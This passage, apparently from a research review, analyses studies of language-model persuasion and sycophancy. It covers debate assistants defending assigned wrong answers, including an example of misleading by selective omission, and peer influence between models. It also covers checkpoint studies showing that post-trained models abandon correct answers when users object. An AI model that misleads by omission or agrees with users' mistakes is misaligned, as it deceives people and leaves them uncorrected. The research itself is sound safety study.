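| GPT-3.5 | None | 26% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 36% | 74.4% | 67.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Excerpt | 39% | 72.4% | 66.6% | 55.2% |
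| GPT-4 | None | 31% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 37% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4 | Excerpt | 43% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 70.0% |

When GPT-4 had no text, its accuracy was 23 points lower with an assistant that had a wrong answer than with a truthful one. When it had an excerpt, the gap was 15 points. For GPT-3.5, the gap shrank only from 19 points to 17, which could easily be chance. The evidence that more text protects the reader therefore comes mainly from GPT-4.

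Readers did much better with any of these assistants than with none, so the comparison with an unaided reader gives a different result. Hou and colleagues report the share of the reader's errors that matched the wrong answer the assistant had received. For GPT-4 with no text, this share was 66.1%. Multiplying it by the error rate of 35% gives a false acceptance rate, $f$, of 23%. The researchers picked the wrong answer at random from three, so an unaided reader would choose it in a third of its errors. GPT-4 alone was wrong 69% of the time, so the baseline, $b$, is also 23%.

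By this measure, the assistant didn't make GPT-4 more likely to choose the wrong answer the assistant was defending. Right answers rose from 31% to 65%, and the other two wrong options together fell from 46% to 12%. Across all six rows of the table, $f - b$ lies between about −3 and +6 points. These estimates are rough because there were few unaided runs and because failures to choose an option counted as errors, which may make the baseline slightly too high. But the 23-point fall seems to reflect the loss of good advice much more than persuasion toward a wrong answer. The assistant probably gave enough real information about the story for readers to rule out some options, and often to find the right one.

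Readers could choose the wrong answer even when the assistant's statements were largely true. In one question, the reader had to say why a character named Walter Towne dreaded going to work. The right answer was that he didn't want to discuss some reports with the union boss. The assistant had instead received the answer that he feared a demerit for being late. It explained, accurately, that the shop steward enforced punctuality and that Walter had been late before. It left out the passage in which Walter decides that his lateness is hardly worth worrying about that morning, and the reader chose the answer about the demerit.

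Hou and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as better at this kind of deception than GPT-3.5. Their evidence is a pilot of 100 trials in which readers advised by GPT-3.5 scored below chance, and they concluded that GPT-3.5 didn't perform well as an assistant. The scores may have been that low because the conversations broke down and the reader never chose an option, so the pilot is weak evidence about how persuasiveness depends on a model's size.

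### Training a persuader with and without an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also uses QuALITY and a language model as the judge, but changes the persuader's training. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on example arguments, then had it argue many times and used a form of DPO to train it to favour the arguments that did better with the judge.

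The DPO stage made a lone persuader more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate. But when two models argued for opposite answers, training them to win did make the judge more accurate. The same pattern appeared in the earlier invented example comparing one adviser with two, in which the truth was easier to defend.

The result suggests that preference optimisation can help or harm a reader, depending on whether anyone argues back. Ordinary chatbots resemble the lone persuader, except that they choose their own answers. A chatbot can therefore improve by choosing the right answer more often, which isn't possible for a persuader that must defend a randomly assigned one.

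### When small and large models disagree

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own positions instead of assigning them a side. Seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters labeled texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choices. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one of them (the reader) the other's label and explanation next to its own and had it decide again. They repeated each step ten times and measured how far the reader's probabilities moved toward the other label. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the reader always switched.

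Most scores were above 0.5, so readers often gave up their first answer. Average scores varied more across readers (standard deviation 0.19) than across persuaders (0.10).

To study the effect of size, the researchers paired a small and a large model from each of three families: Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but mostly because of cases in which a model faced a copy of itself. These cases are unusual because a model can disagree with its copy only on texts that it labels inconsistently, which made up between 1% and 8% of the total for the three large models. In mixed pairs, larger models had no general advantage. The small Llama and Gemma models were at least as influential as the large ones, while the small Qwen model had little success against the large one.

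This is weaker evidence about size than it seems, because the reader changes along with the persuader. Each family has only two mixed pairings, with the small model trying to persuade the large one or the reverse. Gemma 27B was the most easily swayed of the large models in the comparison, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89, so the small Gemma may have succeeded because its reader was easy to persuade. A fairer test would present both models' arguments to the same third model. The experiment does show that a small model can overturn a much larger one's judgement.

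Smaller persuaders also caused stronger *backfire*, in which the reader favors its original label more strongly after reading the opposing argument. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that a reader may treat a poor explanation as evidence for its own view. If people react the same way, a small model's weak arguments would make them somewhat less likely to accept its wrong answers, but also less likely to accept its correct ones.

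A high influence score doesn't mean the reader was misled, because the persuader may have had the right label. Exchanging arguments mostly improved accuracy on sarcasm, the hardest of the three tasks, and generally reduced it on judging whether a text was positive or negative, the easiest. Small readers gained more from large persuaders than large readers did from small ones, as would be expected if the larger models were right more often.

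### The size of the reader

Roy (2025) varied the size of both the persuading model and the model standing in for the reader in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology. Nine models played people with different backgrounds, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher. One model wrote an argument for or against a propaganda statement, and another answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the argument. Four of the nine models were versions of Qwen1.5 with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which allows a comparison of sizes within one family.

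Among these four, making the persuader larger had little effect on persuasion and sometimes reduced it. The reader's size mattered much more, but persuasion did not rise or fall steadily with it. The 7-billion-parameter reader changed its answers most, and the 14-billion-parameter reader hardly changed them. Across all nine models, the most persuasive scored about 26% higher than the least persuasive, while average scores for readers ranged from about 0.04 to 0.25.

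The measure itself could explain part of this. Roy scales the five answers before and after the argument so that each set adds up to one, which gives two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. The score is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The score measures how much the pattern of answers changed, but not whether the reader moved toward or away from the argument. It can also miss a complete change of mind. Suppose a reader's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on all five questions. After scaling, both sets of answers become five equal shares of 0.2, so the divergence is zero. A larger model may well answer differently worded questions more consistently than a smaller one, and would then score low even if the argument had convinced it. The 14-billion-parameter model's low score could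 therefore mean either that it resisted the argument or that it answered the questions consistently.

Together, the two studies are good reason to use the same reader for every persuader being compared. If larger models are both more persuasive and harder to persuade, a test that pairs each model with a copy of itself could show no effect of size.

### A small model trained on tweets

Training can make a small model outperform larger ones on at least some measures of persuasion. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.6 million pairs of similar tweets from company accounts. In most pairs, both tweets came from the same account within 45 days of each other, but one had received many more likes. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-1.5-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, to predict likes, write tweets that would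 earn a given number of likes, and rewrite weak tweets as stronger ones. The best version also learned from the original model's explanations of why one tweet had done better.

A separate model then compared the rewritten tweets in a tournament that gave each competitor an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players.

| Model | Elo rating for rewriting tweets |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B after training | 1304 |
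| GPT-4o | 1251 |
| GPT-4 | 1202 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1187 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1092 |
| Vicuna 13B before training | 877 |

A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$. By this formula, training raised the small model's chance of beating GPT-4 from about 13% to 64%.

The judge, however, was another copy of Vicuna 13B, trained on the same tweets as the winner and on the test tweets, with the best method the researchers had found. It probably favored the same features in tweets as the winner did, including any that don't actually earn likes. A tweet can also earn more likes without changing anyone's beliefs, so the tournament doesn't show that the trained model could convince more people of a wrong answer.

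The political experiments in the previous section are better evidence for the same general claim because they used human readers. In those experiments, reward-model selection made the small Llama model more persuasive than the large one without selection. Singh and colleagues argue that rules based on a model's training computation can therefore miss much of its persuasive effect. This seems right even if the tournament exaggerates the small model's lead.

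### Different tests, different rankings

The studies above use "persuasive" to mean several things, from changing a label to collecting likes. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, tested how much these differences matter by running nine published methods on the same 15 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to recent commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks included writing misleading evidence for a false fact, persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, rewriting a text to be more persuasive, and tricking another model into saying a secret word. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini wherever a method needed a reader to persuade.

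Eight of the methods gave reliable scores, meaning that different halves of a method's test items ranked the models in much the same order. But the methods agreed poorly with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 between pairs of methods (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Correcting for measurement noise raised the average only to 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

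Most of the methods rank the smallest models near the bottom. The average correlation between methods was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five they reached through developers' services, which include the most capable models. The claim that very small models are poor persuaders therefore holds for most of these tests, but a ranking of leading models may depend almost entirely on the choice of test.

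Part of the disagreement comes from models that decline some tasks. The false-facts method is closest to the subject of this report because it measures how often a reader gives a wrong answer after reading a model's argument for it. More capable models tended to score lower on this test, with a correlation of −0.57 between score and general capability. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its texts. When it did support the claim, the reader gave the wrong answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

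The overall score can make a model with weaker arguments look much more persuasive. A model that supports the claim in 36% of its texts and succeeds in 91% of those scores about 33%, if its other texts persuade nobody. A model that supports the claim 88% of the time and succeeds at the median rate scores about 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% may somewhat overstate its persuasiveness, because a model that declines selectively might defend the false claims that are easiest to believe.

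The two parts of this calculation correspond to propensity and ability, and post-training may change them in opposite directions. Safety training can make a model refuse to argue for a falsehood, which lowers its score in experiments that assign it a side. But the errors it makes without being assigned a side may remain just as convincing, since refusing to state a falsehood depends on detecting it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that users will notice the model's mistakes.

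General capability also accounts for some of the agreement between methods. One test measures how far a model shifts another model's opinion on social and political issues. Its ranking of the 15 models had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on ordinary tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Controlling for capability lowered the average agreement between methods from 0.25 to 0.15. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat their explanations of the disagreement as tentative because only eight methods were reliable. The models also differ in family and post-training, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

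Small changes to a test can also affect its results. The ninth method, in which a model defends an assigned wrong answer in a debate with two others, was the least reliable. The researchers had limited each message to 512 tokens. When they generated answers without the limit, the method became reliable but ranked the models very differently. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.21.

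### Do model readers predict human ones?

Ajwani and colleagues asked three models to rate the same wrong answers that people had rated, before and after an explanation. Each model's rating was whichever of "1", "3" and "5" it assigned the highest probability of coming next. On the commonsense questions, Vicuna 33B's average rose from 1.64 to 3.01, WizardLM 70B's rose from 3.35 to 3.70, and Mixtral 8x7B's hardly changed, from 2.61 to 2.59. People's averages rose by between 0.06 and 0.57, depending on which model had written the explanation. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the explanations had a large effect or none, depending on which model stood in for people.

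The models were also poor judges of the writing. People rated the fluency of the explanations between 4.46 and 4.85 out of 5, while the models' averages on the same questions ranged from 1.30 to 3.08. The paper lists each model rater's average convincingness score as identical for explanations by GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is either an error in the table or a sign that the ratings barely depended on the text. Ajwani and colleagues advise caution, noting that Mixtral gave every explanation the same score on one set of questions.

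Some model readers respond to explanations differently from people. In one of Laustsen and colleagues' checks, Llama 70B's task was to change Qwen 72B's label. The influence score was 0.13 when both models' explanations were visible but 0.53 when Qwen was shown only the two labels. Hiding Qwen's own earlier answer raised the score to 0.76. But in the headline study by Danry and colleagues, a false verdict shifted people's judgments more when it came with an explanation. The comparison isn't exact, because the labels-only condition removed Qwen's own explanation as well as Llama's, and Llama 70B's scores as a reader changed much less under the same conditions. Still, an experimenter who used Qwen as the reader might conclude that explanations make persuasion harder.

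Confidence may also work differently in models and people. The models that labelled texts most consistently on their own tended to be the easiest to sway, with a correlation of 0.61. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confident and right were the hardest to persuade. These findings don't strictly conflict, since the first compares models and the second compares people's answers, but they suggest that a model's consistency is a poor substitute for a person's confidence.

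Model readers may be more useful for ranking persuaders than for estimating how many people would be misled. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Claude model in place of GPT-4.1 mini as the reader. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, far more closely than rankings from different tests correlated with each other. But this check used only 20 items per test, and in the test about eating less meat, the ranking depended on whom the reader model played. When the same model played one person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.30.

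Direct checks against people are rarer. For one method, Dementaviciute and colleagues compared their model judge with 211 human verdicts on which of two written justifications was more persuasive, and the two agreed 77% of the time. They also cite an earlier review, which found strong agreement with people for methods that score arguments but mixed agreement for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. The mixed findings are the relevant ones for the false acceptance rate, which concerns belief.

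Training a model on human reactions seems to make it a better stand-in. Singh and colleagues asked models which of two similar tweets had received more likes, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time, while Vicuna was right 46% of the time before training and 79% after. The reward model in the political experiments was also tested on new readers, which is a stronger test than agreement with past data, and the replies it chose for the Llama models shifted those readers' views more. But it learned to predict persuasion in general. To estimate how often people accept a model's mistakes, a stand-in would have to be trained on people's judgments of both right and wrong answers.

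## Agreement with users' mistakes at each training stage

In most of the experiments so far, the wrong answer came from the model or the researchers. It can also come from the user, when the model confirms a mistaken belief they mention. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia will probably get "Canberra", but if they add that they think it's Sydney, the model may agree. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this form of sycophancy because their questions don't include anyone's opinion.

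Suppose 200 people each ask a question and mention a wrong answer. Model A gets 90% of these questions right when users offer no opinion, but gives up 40% of those right answers when users suggest a wrong one. Model B gets 80% right and gives up 10% of them. If both models still miss the questions they would have missed anyway, A gives 108 people the right answer and B gives 144, so A is worse for people who need correcting despite its higher test score.

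The studies below score the model's reply but don't measure whether users believed it, so they give neither a false acceptance rate nor an effect on belief. Many users would have kept their mistaken belief anyway, so the main harm is that the model doesn't correct them.

### Following one model through training

To see when a model starts to agree with users' mistakes, researchers need *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Many developers release only the finished model, or the finished model and the *base* model, which has had no post-training. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models after pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. It releases the same later checkpoints for its Tülu 3 models, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1. Any difference between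 two neighbouring checkpoints comes from the training between them, although a stage can change both the data and the training method at once.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. It used four sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model first answered every question without a suggestion from the user. The researchers counted sycophancy only on questions the model had got right, because following a user's guess on a question it can't answer may reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy.

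They also measured how firmly the model held each answer:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{model's answer}) - \log p(\text{user's suggestion})$$

The *push* is the amount by which the user's remark shrinks this gap. A model can switch to the user's suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the user's wrong answer 10%, a gap of about 1.9. A push of 2 puts the wrong answer ahead. If post-training changes the probabilities to 98% and 0.5%, the gap is about 5.3, and the same push leaves the right answer ahead.

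Post-training widened the gap between the models' leading answers and the runners-up by a factor of about two to twenty. When the user's opinion came before the question, released models therefore generally switched answers less often than their base models, even though the opinion did not push them any less. A low switching rate in such a test may reflect this wider gap more than resistance to the user, and the wider gap also makes a model's wrong answers harder to correct.

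Part of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B had nothing to do with agreement. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, but it had between half and all of that effect.

### When the user objects

The results were quite different when the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. They gave up at most 20% of them at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none in the firmest fifth. Released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

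The effect of each training stage varied by model family. Tülu 3 agreed with users' mistakes most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 agreed with them more often after each successive stage. Accuracy on the plain MMLU questions barely changed, so an accuracy test would have shown almost none of these differences. OLMo 2 scored 56% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% at the end of training, and Tülu 3 stayed at 63–64%.

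Models changed their answers even more often when the objection named a wrong answer. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models changed 61–100% of their correct answers, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at each post-training stage, while Tülu 3 changed between a third and three-quarters, depending on the stage. Qwen2.5's released model changed only about a quarter, fewer than its base model did.

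Yao and colleagues conclude that how often post-trained models give up an answer is unrelated to how firmly they hold it. This was true of OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 when the user named an alternative. The conclusion is too strong for cases where the user objected without naming one, because every post-trained model then kept its firm answers more often than its weak ones. The models answered with a single letter, and they might behave differently if they wrote out their reasoning first.

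### A larger set of checkpoints

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 lineages (paths from a base model to a released one) through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Every checkpoint judged 240 short moral stories, and selected checkpoints also judged 240 factual claims based on TruthfulQA, half of them true.

The researchers wrote the model's first answer themselves and ran every item with both possible answers. The user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the answer without giving an alternative, or made a neutral remark. The main measure is how much more often the model switched after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. The neutral remark is an important control because some models abandon answers without any pressure. OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

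The method distinguishes the effect of user pressure from instability in the model's answers, but it distinguishes sycophancy from ignorance less well than the method of Yao and colleagues, because it counts a switch whether the model abandons a right answer or corrects a wrong one. On the factual claims, the researchers also compared how far models followed the user's opinion when their first answer was right and when it was wrong. OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 0.42 when its first answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong, so being right made little difference to how far it followed the user.

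On the moral stories, models in most lineages already agreed with users' mistakes before post-training. OLMo 3 7B's score rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. Apertus 8B scored 10 points as a base model, 27 after supervised fine-tuning and 30 at release. K2-Horizon 3.7B agreed with users' mistakes from its first available checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, the score changed by a median of 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

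### Which mistakes a model confirms

Post-training had a more consistent effect on *which* items a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these items for each released model, first from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then by also using the items that checkpoint gave way on. For the factual claims, the table shows how much of the remaining prediction error the second step removed. A figure near 0% means the second step barely helped.

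| Released model | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Best model from the same base with other post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 6% | 67% | 93% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 8% | 89% | 93% | 32% |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 10% | 33% | 95% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 22% | 85% | 92% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 4% | 46% | 76% | 2% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2% | 59% | 97% | 13% |

SFT and DPO both shaped the final pattern, and SFT accounted for most of it in OLMo's Think models, which reason before they answer. The DPO figures are high partly because the later reinforcement learning changed little.

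Two models with similar average scores can fail different users. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which share an 8-billion-parameter base model, both judged a moral story in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of abandoning its first verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised Llama's only from 49% to 60%. The researchers picked this story because the two models differed so much on it, so it isn't typical.

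### Where the checkpoint studies disagree

Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely abandon an answer under a plain objection, and they attribute giving way to post-training. Huang and Cai found that models usually give way even before post-training. The studies may disagree largely because they used different models and types of pressure. OLMo 3's base model had already seen instruction-style data, and Yao and colleagues didn't test it. They also couldn't test the OLMo 2 base model in conversation, because it stopped answering with a letter. In OLMo 3 7B, the late-pretraining jump was larger for stated opinions than for plain objections, where the score rose only from −3 to 17 points.

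The studies agree better on Llama 3.1 8B, which both tested. Both found that Tülu 3 8B yielded less than Meta's own post-trained version when the user named an alternative answer. The results differ more for the base model. Huang and Cai measured only a 6-point effect of an opposing opinion on its factual answers, and a larger effect in all three released models built on it. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the base model abandoned about half of its correct answers when the user named an alternative. Their figure doesn't subtract switches that would have happened anyway, which could explain part of the difference.

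Neither study supports blaming preference optimisation alone. SFT was enough to make both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 give way to objections, and DPO then made one model give way more and the other less. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theorem that preference training can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on what it rewards.

### Larger models hold on to more right answers

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, compared 14 instruction-tuned models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. The models answered 42,608 factual questions with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with a wrong one. The researchers phrased the opinions in 21 ways.

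When the user suggested a wrong answer, models got wrong about 20% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own, averaged over topics. Larger models did this less often, but most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters. When a model had been wrong on its own and the user suggested another wrong answer, it found the right one only about 10% of the time, with no consistent trend by size.

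The phrasing of the opinion had a large effect. Accuracy fell from 57% to 28% with the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" This may overstate sycophancy, since repeating X is arguably a literal reply to the question. Some other counted errors are also doubtful. Models often changed their answer to "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?", but the researchers note that in questions like this the user's suggestion may name a broader or narrower category. Changing "snake" to "reptile", for example, doesn't mislead the user.

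The flattening above 10 billion parameters is consistent with a smaller test by Yao and colleagues. Among Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the influence of a user's opinion didn't decrease with model size, and larger base models were only slightly more resistant to changing their answers.

Huang and Cai's factual results suggest that size may still help beyond that point. The table shows the rate at which models switched after an opposing opinion minus the rate after a neutral remark, in percentage points.

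| Post-training | Smaller model (7B or 8B): base → released | Larger model (32B or 70B): base → released |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 39 → 50 | 35 → 29 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 39 → 68 | 35 → 33 |
| Tülu 3 | 6 → 12 | 20 → 13 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 6 → 22 | 20 → 9 |
| Hermes 3 | 6 → 25 | 20 → 16 |

Post-training made all five smaller models give in to users more often and all five larger ones give in less often. The pattern was weaker in each model's normal chat format. The smaller models still gave in more often, but so did two of the larger ones, slightly, and one didn't change. Across both formats, the released 32B and 70B models gave in less often than their smaller counterparts in nine of ten comparisons. All these models come from only two base families, though. The first answer was also wrong half the time, so giving in less often also means accepting fewer valid corrections.

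### Newer models and repeated arguments

Newer models aren't necessarily better at sticking to right answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* introduces DuET-PD, a test in which a model answers a multiple-choice question and then faces three rounds of argument. The arguments favour a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and the right answer if it was wrong. The questions cover academic knowledge and safety, and for safety questions the "right" answer is the safe option.

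The table compares three open models with their successors. Each figure is a share of the answers that could have changed.

| Older → newer model | Right answers lost, knowledge | Right answers lost, safety | Wrong answers corrected, knowledge | Wrong answers corrected, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 (8B) | 95% → 97% | 81% → 94% | 98% → 99% | 91% → 72% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 → v0.3 | 73% → 83% | 46% → 67% | 88% → 95% | 28% → 48% |
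| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 (7B) | 68% → 90% | 44% → 75% | 85% → 98% | 33% → 66% |

All three newer models gave up more right answers than their older versions did. But the newer Mistral and Qwen models also accepted more true corrections, so they had become easier to persuade, rightly or wrongly. Only Llama 3.1 clearly got worse on the safety questions, where it accepted more false arguments and fewer true ones. The researchers suggest that heavier preference training may be responsible, but they compared only finished models and couldn't separate its effect from those of other changes between releases.

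GPT-4o was the most resistant model on the knowledge questions, but it still lost 51% of its right answers. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 27%. The paper describes the 27% as the share of right answers the model kept, but that share was 49%.

Repeating the wrong answer three times made open models abandon 76% of their right answers on average, slightly more than arguments with evidence did (74%). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandoned 32% after repetition and 41% after arguments with evidence. These stronger models may have been responding more to the content of the argument, but that would offer little protection against invented evidence.

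### Training a model to resist only false corrections

The same researchers used DPO to make Llama 3.1 8B harder to mislead. They took conversations in which the model had faced false arguments and used GPT-4o mini to write replies refuting those arguments. The training pairs favoured these replies over the model's original replies, and correct answers over the ones it had given. A version called Holistic DPO added pairs that favoured accepting true corrections.

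| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Right answers lost, knowledge | Wrong answers corrected, knowledge | Right answers lost, safety | Wrong answers corrected, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Trained only to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion made it reject nearly all true corrections as well. Holistic DPO worked much better on the safety questions, where the model kept most of its right answers and accepted true corrections about as often as before. But on the knowledge questions, it still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers.

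A likely reason for the difference is that a model must be able to tell false corrections from true ones to reject only the false ones. It may recognise a safe option from the wording alone, but it needs the relevant knowledge to answer an academic question. Llama 3.1 8B got only 37% of the knowledge questions right at the start, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The test questions were new to the model, but they came from the same two collections as the training questions and used the same kinds of argument. The results may therefore not apply to real users, who state their mistakes in less orderly ways.
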